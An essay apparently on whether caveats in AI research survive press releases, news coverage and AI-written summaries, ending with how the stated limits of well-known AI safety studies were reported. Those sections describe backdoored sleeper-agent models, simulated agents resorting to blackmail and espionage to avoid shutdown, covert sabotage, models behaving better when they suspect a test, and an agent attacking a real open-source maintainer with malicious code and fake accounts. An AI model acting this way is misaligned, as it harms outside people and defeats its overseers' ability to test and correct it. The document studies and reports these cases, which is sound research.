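No published experiment appears to have compared readers' responses to an account of AI research with and without its caveats. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested wording rather than caveats. American adults read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language, and gave their views on AI before and after. Across the 718 people who read these pages, the wording made little or no difference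 to almost every answer.

Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. One sitting was therefore enough to change some opinions, and the experiment could detect the change, so the wording result wasn't simply due to an insensitive experiment. The limitations trial had no such check. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who failed a reading test, which ensured that the remaining participants had taken in the text.

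An experiment on caveats could borrow both features. Readers would each see one short summary of an AI study, in one of five versions. For the file-leak study, these might be:

| Version | Main claim | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claim | AI agents leak company files when facing replacement | None |
| Broad claim with limitations | The same | We tested one model in a mock office and ran no trials without the replacement message |
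| Narrow claim | An AI model in a mock office leaked a confidential file in 24 of 80 test runs | None |
| Broad claim with a modest note | AI agents leak company files when facing replacement | Epistemic status: 60% confident |
| Broad claim with the missing result | The same | In a later test without the message, the agent leaked the file just as often |

The last version is the sensitivity check. If even that text doesn't change readers' answers, they aren't reading carefully enough for the other comparisons to be informative.

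The main outcome should be a forecast, not a rating of confidence. Lower confidence isn't always better, as Bowman's examples of underclaiming show, and the limitations trial couldn't establish whether 4.4 was nearer the right answer than 4.6. The experimenters could use real studies for which somebody later ran the missing comparison or tested other models, ask readers to predict the later result, and measure how far off they were. Someone who dismissed the finding entirely would score as badly as someone who believed the headline. The experimenters would also ask readers to rate their trust in the authors and their agreement with the broad claim, which would test Klein's worry.

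The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, each version needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 1.28)²/*d*² ≈ 21/*d*²

readers. The limitations trial used a *d* of 0.4, which gives 131 per version. A *d* of 0.2 corresponds to half a point on its confidence scale and needs 525 per version, or 2,625 for all five. Hou and colleagues excluded about 9% of their responses, so the experimenters should recruit about 2,900 members of the public, and a few more to allow for similar answers among people who read about the same study.

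That many AI researchers would be hard to find. If each researcher instead read five different studies, each in a different version, about 370 would be enough, assuming each person's answers are modestly correlated. At the response rate of the limitations trial, recruiting them would take roughly 6,000 invitations. Some researchers would guess the purpose after seeing several versions, so the experimenters should also analyse first answers separately.

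If the narrow claim improved forecasts and stating the limitations did not, authors should put their effort into titles and abstracts. If stating the limitations helped the public but not the researchers, the clinicians in the 2014 trial had probably already allowed for the caveats. Klein would be right if the modest note raised both trust in the authors and agreement with the broad claim. The hardest part of this experiment would probably be finding 20 or 30 AI studies that left out a comparison someone has since run.

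## Do caveats survive press coverage and AI summaries?

In the experiments on readers, researchers showed people the caveat directly. Outside an experiment, a caveat reaches people only if the press release, news story or AI summary they read includes it. Press officers and scientists often assume that journalists will cut a caveat or drop the story because of it. A group at Cardiff University tested both assumptions on health news. The evidence on AI summaries is more recent, and some of it concerns summaries of AI research.

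### A trial of 312 press releases

Health stories often turn a correlation into a cause. If a study finds that people who drink wine get cancer more often, the headline may be that wine raises cancer risk. Describing the file-leak study with the phrase "when facing replacement" also turns a correlation into a cause. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to prevent this by changing press releases, because journalists take much of their content from them.

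Nine British press offices, at journals, universities and research funders, sent the team drafts of their health-related press releases shortly before issuing them. The team chose at random what to suggest for each of the 312 releases.

| Group | Releases | What the team suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Matched claims | 64 | A headline and main claim that fit the evidence, such as "may increase" for an observational study and "increases" for an experiment |
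| Explicit statement | 79 | A sentence on whether the study can establish a cause |
| Both | 80 | Both of these changes |
| Control | 89 | An irrelevant change of word, such as "drink" for "beverage" |

An overly cautious headline about a randomised experiment also counted as a mismatch, so the trial did not simply measure caution. But about three-quarters of the releases covered observational studies, and for those the explicit statement was a caveat.

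Press officers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. The team then searched newspapers, websites and broadcasts for 28 days after each release and collected 2,257 news items. Two people who did not know which group a release belonged to coded every item.

### Two ways of analysing the trial

Adams and colleagues compared news from releases randomly assigned to receive a suggestion with news from the rest, whether or not the press officer used the suggestion. They also compared releases that went out with the careful wording to those without it, ignoring the random assignment.

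| News items with | By assigned group | By what was released |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| An explicit statement about cause | 15% against 10% | 20% against under 1% |

The differences between the assigned groups are small because their press releases ended up similar. Many drafts were already carefully worded when they reached the team, and press officers rejected most of the suggested headlines and about four in ten of the suggested statements. Headlines matched the evidence in 76% of releases assigned a matched claim, compared with 70% of the others. Explicit statements appeared in 40% of the releases assigned one and 17% of the rest.

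Only the comparison by assigned group supports a causal claim, because only that comparison keeps the random assignment. In that comparison, the difference in headlines is the only one too large to attribute to chance. So the trial established only that sending suggestions to press officers raised the share of news headlines that matched the evidence, by about four percentage points. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the whole gain came from the group assigned both changes, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group assigned matched claims alone. The trial was too small to compare the four groups reliably.

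The larger differences, found by comparing press releases as they were issued, are correlations. A press office that writes careful headlines may also pick clearer studies or deal with better journalists. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the same one their trial asked press officers to state about other people's research.

Even so, journalists very probably copied the explicit statements from the releases. If they had been adding their own, some would have appeared in stories whose release had none, but almost none did. The two analyses also agree. If a fifth of stories repeat a statement in their release, then raising the share of releases with one from 17% to 40% should raise the share of stories with one by 0.20 × 23, or about 4.6 points. The actual gain was 5 points.

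A caveat has little chance of reaching the news unless it is in the press release, and even then four in five stories will leave it out. Careful wording in the release's headline was associated with a 28-point increase in similarly worded news headlines, while an explicit caveat in the release was associated with an increase of about 20 points in stories that included one. Adams and colleagues usually placed the caveat in the body of the release because press officers had little time to get new quotations approved. They expected a caveat in a scientist's quotation to survive more often, but did not test this.

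### Whether caveats cost coverage

Careful wording did not measurably reduce coverage. Among releases grouped by assignment, 55% got at least one news story, with or without a suggestion to match the claims to the evidence. When the suggestion was to add an explicit statement, 53% got a story, against 56% without it. The interval for that difference runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of less than one, so a small loss of coverage is still possible. Releases that actually went out with a statement got more coverage than the others (66% against 52%), perhaps because those studies were more newsworthy for other reasons.

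Two earlier studies also found no disadvantage to including caveats. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and pooled the two sets to study caveats.

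Of 428 press releases about correlational research, 62 (14%) had a caveat about cause. Releases with a caveat got news coverage 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. When the release had a caveat, 46% of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it didn't. The 46% is much higher than the 20% in the later trial, probably because the trial counted only explicit statements about cause and effect.

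Sumner and colleagues also doubted that exaggeration attracts journalists, but their evidence on this is less clear. In each sample, releases that overstated a cause got slightly more coverage than the rest. Across both samples, 57 of 95 exaggerated releases (60%) got a story, compared with 124 of 251 others (49%). That difference falls just short of statistical significance, so press officers who suspect a small advantage may be right. Among the journal releases, however, those that exaggerated health advice got less coverage than the others.

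Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of press releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% a year later, after the 2014 count had attracted a lot of attention. They could not establish that the count caused the fall. News stories still tended to match the release, overstating the claim in 69% of cases when the release did and 16% when it didn't.

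A press officer who faithfully summarises a paper will repeat any causal claim the paper itself makes, and Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the observational papers in their sample made one.

All these figures come from health research, most of it British, where scientists reach journalists through press officers. AI companies usually write their own announcements, but writers covering AI also copy them, as they did with METR's summary paragraph.

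### AI summaries in 2024 and 2025

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Peters and Chin-Yee, is the best-known test of whether AI models keep the limits of a finding. Ten models wrote its 4,900 summaries, which covered 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full clinical articles. Those models are now out of date, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

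Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it was about people or things in general instead of a stated group, was in the present tense, or recommended action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug an effective and safe option for them and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

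For the 100 clinical articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries had broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, not of shares. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would.

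The researchers also asked the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, which overall roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of broad conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
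| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Nobody knows why the request backfired. Claude was the exception, and across three versions its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Some conclusions were counted as broad only because "reduced" had become "reduces". Readers do seem to interpret the present tense more broadly, although the evidence for the general public is mixed. The models were also held to a high standard, because they were compared with experts writing for doctors, and those experts have little reason to exaggerate. A third of the university press releases in the 2014 count overstated a causal claim, so the models may have been no worse than a press office.

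### Abstracts and rewrites

A model can also overstate a finding because it has seen only the abstract, since many journals put the full text behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate about 14,000 papers from eight journals in different fields. The model scored how strongly each paper stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions, on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated the discussion as the most cautious in six of the journals, but the ratings for the humanities and social science journals were similar across all three sections.

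Thelwall did not check the ratings against human readers, because the aim was to learn how a model would interpret each part. All eight journals have the same publisher, so other journals may differ. But if a caveat appears only in the discussion, where Thelwall found the most caution, a model given only the abstract cannot repeat it.

Gringras and Salahshoor found that about half the abstracts they audited generalised to all of AI, and even a faithful summary of such an abstract will mislead. A journalist or a model working from one could not report that the researchers had tested, for example, GPT-4o mini with its reasoning mode off and no web search.

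Rewriting by AI models removes some of the remaining caution. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. Another model judged whether each new sentence was more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% of the news versions. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

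The news versions by Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 often introduced findings with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which present a finding as established. GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original "We find" and distorted certainty less often. These were mostly small, cheap models, so larger ones may do better. People disagreed a good deal about which of two sentences was more certain, although the judging model was closer to their average opinion than a typical person was.

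Repeated rewriting can make claims sound increasingly certain. When Claude 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% expressed more certainty after one round and 40% did after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

No simple setting or instruction solves the distortion. Belem and colleagues reduced it by changing the prompt, but did not eliminate it. They found that having the model always choose the most likely next word made it worse, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that a nearly equivalent setting made broad conclusions much rarer. Both results could be right, because the teams used different models and Belem and colleagues measured certainty while Peters and Chin-Yee measured breadth.

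This means that a caveat is easily lost if it depends on a hedging word such as "may". Numbers can be lost too, because the most common change in the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee studied was from a claim about a specified quantity to a claim about a whole category. A caveat is probably most likely to survive when the sentence makes no sense without it. A rewrite of "An AI model in a mock office leaked a confidential file" would still need to mention an office, though a careless one could drop the word "mock".

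A caveat's position seems to matter less, provided the model has the whole text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely model summaries matched the beginning and end of the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages were 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the end. The sources included product reviews and news material but apparently no research papers, so this is only weak evidence that a limitations section at the end is at a disadvantage.

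### How SmoothScore rates a claim

In October 2026, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett published *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, which introduces a way to measure overstatement in the cited reports that AI agents write after searching the web. They call it smoothing when a report draws a more decisive conclusion from several sources than those sources support. Checking whether a cited source supports the claim won't detect smoothing, because at least one source usually does.

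Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four and GPT-5 the last.

1. The model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges or conditions that go with them.
2. For each conclusion, it goes through every document the report cites twice, collecting quotations that support the conclusion and then quotations that a sceptic would hold against it.
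3. It lists the separate questions that the documents address, such as how well a method performs and what it costs, and merges duplicates.
4. It sorts the quotations under these questions, so that evidence for and against the same point is in one place.
5. GPT-5 decides how much someone would have to change the conclusion to make it faithful to the evidence, and scores it from 1 to 5.

To illustrate the scores, suppose an agent cites the file-leak study and the second team's study, in which an old model never worked out how to attach a file. These claims are invented, and a judge might reasonably score some of them a point higher or lower.

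| Score | Change the claim needs | A claim that might get this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | In a mock office, one model leaked a file in 24 of 80 runs, and an older model that couldn't attach files leaked none |
| 2 | An added caveat | AI models sometimes leak files in simulated offices |
| 3 | A different scope, cause or level of certainty | AI agents leak files in about 30% of tests |
| 4 | A much narrower or more mixed conclusion | AI agents leak company files when facing replacement |
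| 5 | A different conclusion | Tests prove that AI agents fight to avoid replacement |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. When two of them scored 73 real claims by hand, they gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them about as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

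### The spread between systems

The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The table gives results for ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research. The GPT and Claude models had a web search tool, Gemini Deep Research is Google's report-writing product, and QUEST and DR Tulu are open-source research agents.

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more | Cited pages the system opened |
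|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Unknown |

The two GPT models had the lowest average scores on all four sets of questions, and Gemini had the highest. The share of materially misleading conclusions on ResearcherBench ranged from about a quarter to more than nine in ten depending on the system, so readers would learn very little about the system they are using from an average for "AI summaries".

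The true spread may be smaller. The judge, GPT-5, is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's systems did best. On the 73 claims that people also scored, GPT-5 gave Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04, a gap of 1.33 points. One of the human scorers gave them 1.96 and 2.71, a gap of only 0.75. The order was the same with that scorer and when older Gemini and Claude models acted as judges. But the scorer agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more, so the percentages in the table are less precise than they look.

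Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. An agent that has to justify a choice tends to omit whatever counts against it. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect, because agents stretched single findings to cover the whole topic.

### Giving a model the full documents

Most of the systems cited pages they had never opened. Luna worked mainly from the extracts its search tool returned, typically 585 characters long, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. The figures for opened pages are not fully comparable between systems, because Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted results and the researchers could count only the pages that the Claude models fetched in full. QUEST opened most of its pages, but a separate model read them and passed on only the parts relevant to what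 QUEST was looking for, which may be why QUEST still smoothed so much.

To test whether full documents help, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some conditions, the models received the full text of every document they had originally cited and could not search. In some, the researchers also told them to state the setting of each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language the sources didn't clearly support.

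| Condition | Luna, claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5, claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped a little, and the two together cut smoothing by more than half in both models. The reports were longer than the originals and still had nearly as many conclusions. In one example the researchers picked by hand, the question was about LIMO and s1, two papers on teaching models to reason from few examples. With web search, Luna wrote that LIMO appeared stronger on a broad range of benchmarks, a claim that scored 4. With the full papers, it wrote that LIMO had reported higher scores but that the two teams had run their tests differently, and this scored 1.

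These instructions worked better than Peters and Chin-Yee's request to avoid inaccuracies. This may be because they name the mistakes to avoid, but the models are also newer and the task is different. Users can paste in instructions like these along with the paper.

Authors can't control either, so they have to plan for a model that gets only a short extract. The rewritten file-leak headline and subtitle, including the warning about the missing trials, total about 220 characters and would fit easily into one of Luna's typical extracts. But the researchers can't choose which passage a search tool returns, so the warning should appear wherever the 30% does, including in the abstract.

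SmoothScore cannot detect a limitation that the original researchers left out, because GPT-5 is allowed to use only the cited documents as evidence. If the file-leak paper had attributed the leaks to the replacement message and never mentioned the missing trials, an agent that repeated that claim could score a perfect 1.

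## What happened to the stated limits of well-known AI safety results

Three of the best-known results in AI safety come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers stated limits in each case, so we can see which ones other people repeated. These limits appear in different places, from the wording of an abstract to page 19 of a technical report.

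### Sleeper Agents (2024)

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models trained to behave well most of the time and badly when they saw a particular cue. It reports that the bad behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models, and that one kind of safety training taught models to hide it better.

The most important limit on the result in "Sleeper Agents" is that the researchers planted the deceptive behaviour themselves. They tested whether safety training removes existing deception, not how often models become deceptive when nobody intends it. Anthropic's web announcement consisted of the abstract and a link to the paper, so people who read only the announcement had to learn of this limit from the abstract's wording.

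| Wording in the abstract | Limit it carries |
|---|---|
| "proof-of-concept examples" | The researchers built these models to test an idea |
| "we train models that" | The models did not develop the behaviour unprompted |
| "If an AI system learned such a deceptive strategy" | Whether one would learn it is a separate question |
| "could fail to remove such deception" | Safety training may not fail every time |

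These limits are in the sentences that state the finding, so an editor can't remove them by cutting a paragraph of caveats. But a paraphrase such as "AI deception survives safety training" loses all four, and Belem and colleagues found that language models often make changes of this kind.

The abstract of "Sleeper Agents" does not mention what the result leaves unshown, such as how likely a model is to become deceptive when nobody trains it to be. It opens with the human capacity for strategic deception, which encourages readers to imagine an AI deceiving people of its own accord. The subtitle is clearer, because it begins with "Training Deceptive LLMs". The nickname is fair, since a sleeper agent is a spy whom somebody has deliberately put in place, but on its own it could easily suggest that the models people use today are already hiding something.

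### Agentic Misalignment (2025)

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several developers, with each model working as an agent in a simulated company. Some models took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage, to achieve their goals or avoid being shut down.

Anthropic wrote in the opening summary of "Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats" that it had seen no evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments. In a later passage on limitations, it added that the scenarios left the models few options besides failure and harm, and that placing so many important details close together might have encouraged the models to use them. The word "could" in the subtitle was also a small caveat.

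Two articles from that summer kept the main limit in the text but not in the title. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) mentions "simulated corporate environments" in its second sentence, and DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which the law firm wrote for its clients, uses the same phrase in its opening paragraph. Both titles also dropped the original's "could". TechTalks wrote that the research "shows" the insider threat, and DLA Piper's subtitle is "When AI becomes the insider threat". Someone who saw only the law firm's title might well think that an AI system had betrayed a company.

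In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison recalled that an earlier version of the blackmail finding, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, had "attracted a lot of media attention". He quoted the original passage, including the words "In these scenarios", and relayed Anthropic's point that other companies' models also used blackmail. So "Claude blackmails people" was too broad because it left out the simulation, and too narrow because it left out other developers' models.

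The simulation caveat is also harder to apply than it looks. jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, called the study "transparent about its limitations" and pointed out that models blackmailed far more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated the situation as a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a simulation could understate the danger. The comparison is only a correlation, but the study doesn't support assuming that the real risk is lower because the setting was simulated.

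jeybird248 also had a complaint about the framing, and thought that the study analysed a phenomenon without offering something "more grounded". A stronger version of this complaint is that a contrived scenario can't justify the phrase "insider threat", which belongs to employees who really do steal from their employers. On this view the limitations passage gives Anthropic cover for an alarming title, as sceptics suspect of caveats in general.

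Some of the same researchers answered objections of this kind a year later in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The opening summary describes four new failures as "not real-world incidents" but "early warning signs". Lynch and colleagues argue that researchers need concrete examples of a failure before anyone can measure it or build safeguards against it. They agree that a striking transcript isn't enough to tell how much to worry. That depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in a real deployment, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. They mostly chose examples in which the model did not mention being tested, but said this was "far from enough" to rule out that it had noticed.

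They also explained that they had searched for scenarios that would produce interesting misbehaviour, often with details tailored to the models they were working with, so their rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in use. One result shows why this selection matters more than the error bars. In a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs. The Wilson intervals are about 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20 and 0% to 16% for 0 out of 20, and they don't overlap, so chance can't explain the gap.

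Even so, Lynch and colleagues warned readers not to rank the models. They thought 20 runs per model were too few, and they had developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a subset of models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might do as badly in a scenario developed around it. This warning is in the text near the chart. The chart's caption explains the intervals but not how the scenario was developed, so anyone who shares only the chart and caption leaves out the more important reason for doubt.

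The follow-up also adds a limit that the 2025 study could not have included, which is that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. Articles from 2025 predate that report, so people who cite them as evidence of what current Claude models do are making the mistake Bowman described, of presenting an old failure as a current one.

### The July 2026 cyber test: the first reports

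In July 2026, while AISI was testing how well AI agents solve cybersecurity challenges, some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* explains near the top that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI also wrote that the attempts had failed, that it knew of no real-world harm, and that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

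Many of AISI's stated limits reached the news. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentioned the internet access and the disabled filters, and quoted AISI's uncertainty about what the agent believed. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reported that safeguards were disabled, that there was no harm, and that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* had the most sensational headline of the three, but the article explained that AISI had no clear indication that the same thing would happen outside testing.

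The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) took a few lines in *Incident Report* to mention the disabled filters in his own summary, then quote the passage in which AISI described the attempts as unsuccessful and reported no known harm.

The same test conditions led other writers to very different conclusions. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, opened its story by listing what the agent had done, "all without human instruction". *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, concluded that an agent may not turn on outsiders unprompted, but that testers can easily create the conditions for an attack. Both descriptions have some basis, because nobody told the agents to attack outsiders and, according to Axios, nobody told them to avoid the internet either. But the Constellation Research article on its own could lead readers to think that AISI had arranged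 the attacks, and The Record's first sentence doesn't mention that AISI had turned off some of the safeguards.

The Record did go on to quote AISI's request that people interpret the incident with "caution and nuance". This caveat is much less useful than the detail about the disabled filters, because readers can't tell from it which conclusion to be cautious about. It resembles the vague warnings tested by van der Bles and colleagues, which lowered people's trust without showing how far off a number might be.

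iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported the caveat and then examined it. AISI had said that the test conditions did not reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially. iTnews pointed out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and ships it without the safety classifiers in its general-release sibling, Fable 5. So the missing classifiers set the test apart from ordinary use of Fable 5 more clearly than from the way invited customers use Mythos 5. A reporter who had copied AISI's sentence would have kept the caveat but made it sound more reassuring than it was.

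Anthropic had a good reason to repeat the test conditions, since they help to explain its model's behaviour. They appear in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, and in the first paragraph of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That paragraph also includes the less flattering fact that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is about one run in five, compared with one in twelve across all 122 runs.

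### The July 2026 cyber test: the October investigation

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of why the incident had happened. AISI's researchers replayed it in simulation with Mythos 5 and other models, and built 100 new simulated scenarios. The main finding of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is that Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said attacking would harm a real person.

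Järviniemi and colleagues listed five limitations, in a section that begins on page 19.

| Limitation | Also in the abstract? |
|---|---|
| The tests were all cybersecurity challenges, and the findings may not extend to other situations | The setting is there, but not the warning |
| The analysis relies on the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify | No |
| The experiments were simulated, and some models noticed | The simulation is, but not its possible effect |
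| Some models recognised a test of alignment, so they might behave worse elsewhere | No |
| The researchers lacked the information about training that they would need to explain the behaviour with confidence | No |

This is a good limitations section by the standards of the language-processing papers that Thaeprasit and colleagues studied. The fourth item matters most, because it concerns whether newer models are safer. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did so in 300 runs. But later models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic's models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

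A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Opus 5.5 behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, its attack rate is

0.60 × (1 − *r*)

If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for zero in 300 runs goes up to about 1.3%. For the rate to stay below that, *r* would have to be about 98% or more. Recognition could still account for a large part of the improvement, and models may recognise tests without writing that they do. But the calculation gives readers a better idea of the caveat's size than "we cannot be confident" does.

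Another limit appears in the middle of the findings and in an appendix, but not in the limitations section. When the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models showed a gap between what they said and what they did. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. The abstract reports "similar results in other models across providers". That is fair for the attacks, which two OpenAI models also attempted, but whether it holds for the gap between words and actions depends on how the question was worded.

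Järviniemi and colleagues handled one caveat especially well. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said that its tools were returning fabricated results, so they left it out of several comparisons and repeated the reason in the caption of each affected chart. But charts often circulate without captions. The chart of attack rates is titled "Most models sometimes executed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks" (attacks that hide malicious code in software other people rely on), and only the caption mentions that the environments were simulated. METR put the setting of its trial in the chart's title and subtitle. A few weeks earlier, AISI itself had put the simulated setting in the title of a post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

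### What the October headlines kept

Of four October articles, only one had any of the five limitations in its headline or summary line. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) is about the July incident, which was real, so a caveat about simulations wouldn't belong in the headline. "Tried" correctly implies that the attempt failed, but the headline doesn't indicate that it happened during a test.

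The headline of Arghire (2026), *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, is easier to misread. "Ignored" is defensible because AISI found that Mythos 5 often did not reason about possible harm. But a reader would naturally conclude that the attack harmed someone, and AISI said in the first paragraph of its October announcement, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that it had not. Adding the word "possible" would have fixed this.

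Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) confuses the incident with the investigation. The warnings were part of the replays, where the models had no internet connection and could not reach anybody. The rest of the headline, "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People", suggests that someone warned Mythos 5 during the real attack and it carried on. Even in the replays, the strongest warning, an explicit instruction not to attack, worked most of the time. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval of about 4% to 30%), which is still worrying but does not fit the description "no mercy".

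The exception was XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Its summary line includes the caveat about newer models, but presents it as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. This is slightly wrong, because AISI's position was that it could not separate the two explanations. The article may have presented this uncertainty as a dispute because a dispute makes a better story. Still, it told readers about the most important limitation in the report, which most people who read only the abstract would miss.

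Reporters and commentators could also make too much of the simulation caveat. Järviniemi and colleagues argued that researchers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had made the same claim in a case involving a real person, and it often gave poor reasons for such claims. Järviniemi and colleagues also cited OpenAI's finding that models expressed such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. A commentator who wrote "the model thought it was only a game" would be repeating a true detail but drawing the conclusion they had warned against.

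### The tally

The table compares the stated limits with the coverage. For October, it includes only headlines and summary lines, so the full articles may mention more of the limits. It leaves out *Sleeper Agents*, so that paper is evidence of where authors can state a limit but not of whether reporters mention it.

| Stated limit | Where the authors put it | Coverage that repeated it |
|---|---|---|
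| *Agentic Misalignment*: the companies were simulated | Opening summary | The openings of TechTalks and DLA Piper, but neither title |
| August: safeguards were off or conditions were unlike ordinary use | Near the top of the announcement | Axios, iTnews, eSecurity Planet, Willison |
| August: no known real-world harm | Technical report | iTnews, eSecurity Planet, Willison |
| August: the agent may have believed it was in a test | AISI's account of the incident | Axios, Engadget, Constellation Research |
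| October: the replays were simulated | Abstract, body and limitations section | None of four |
| October: newer models may have recognised the test | Body and limitations section | XenoSpectrum, one of four |
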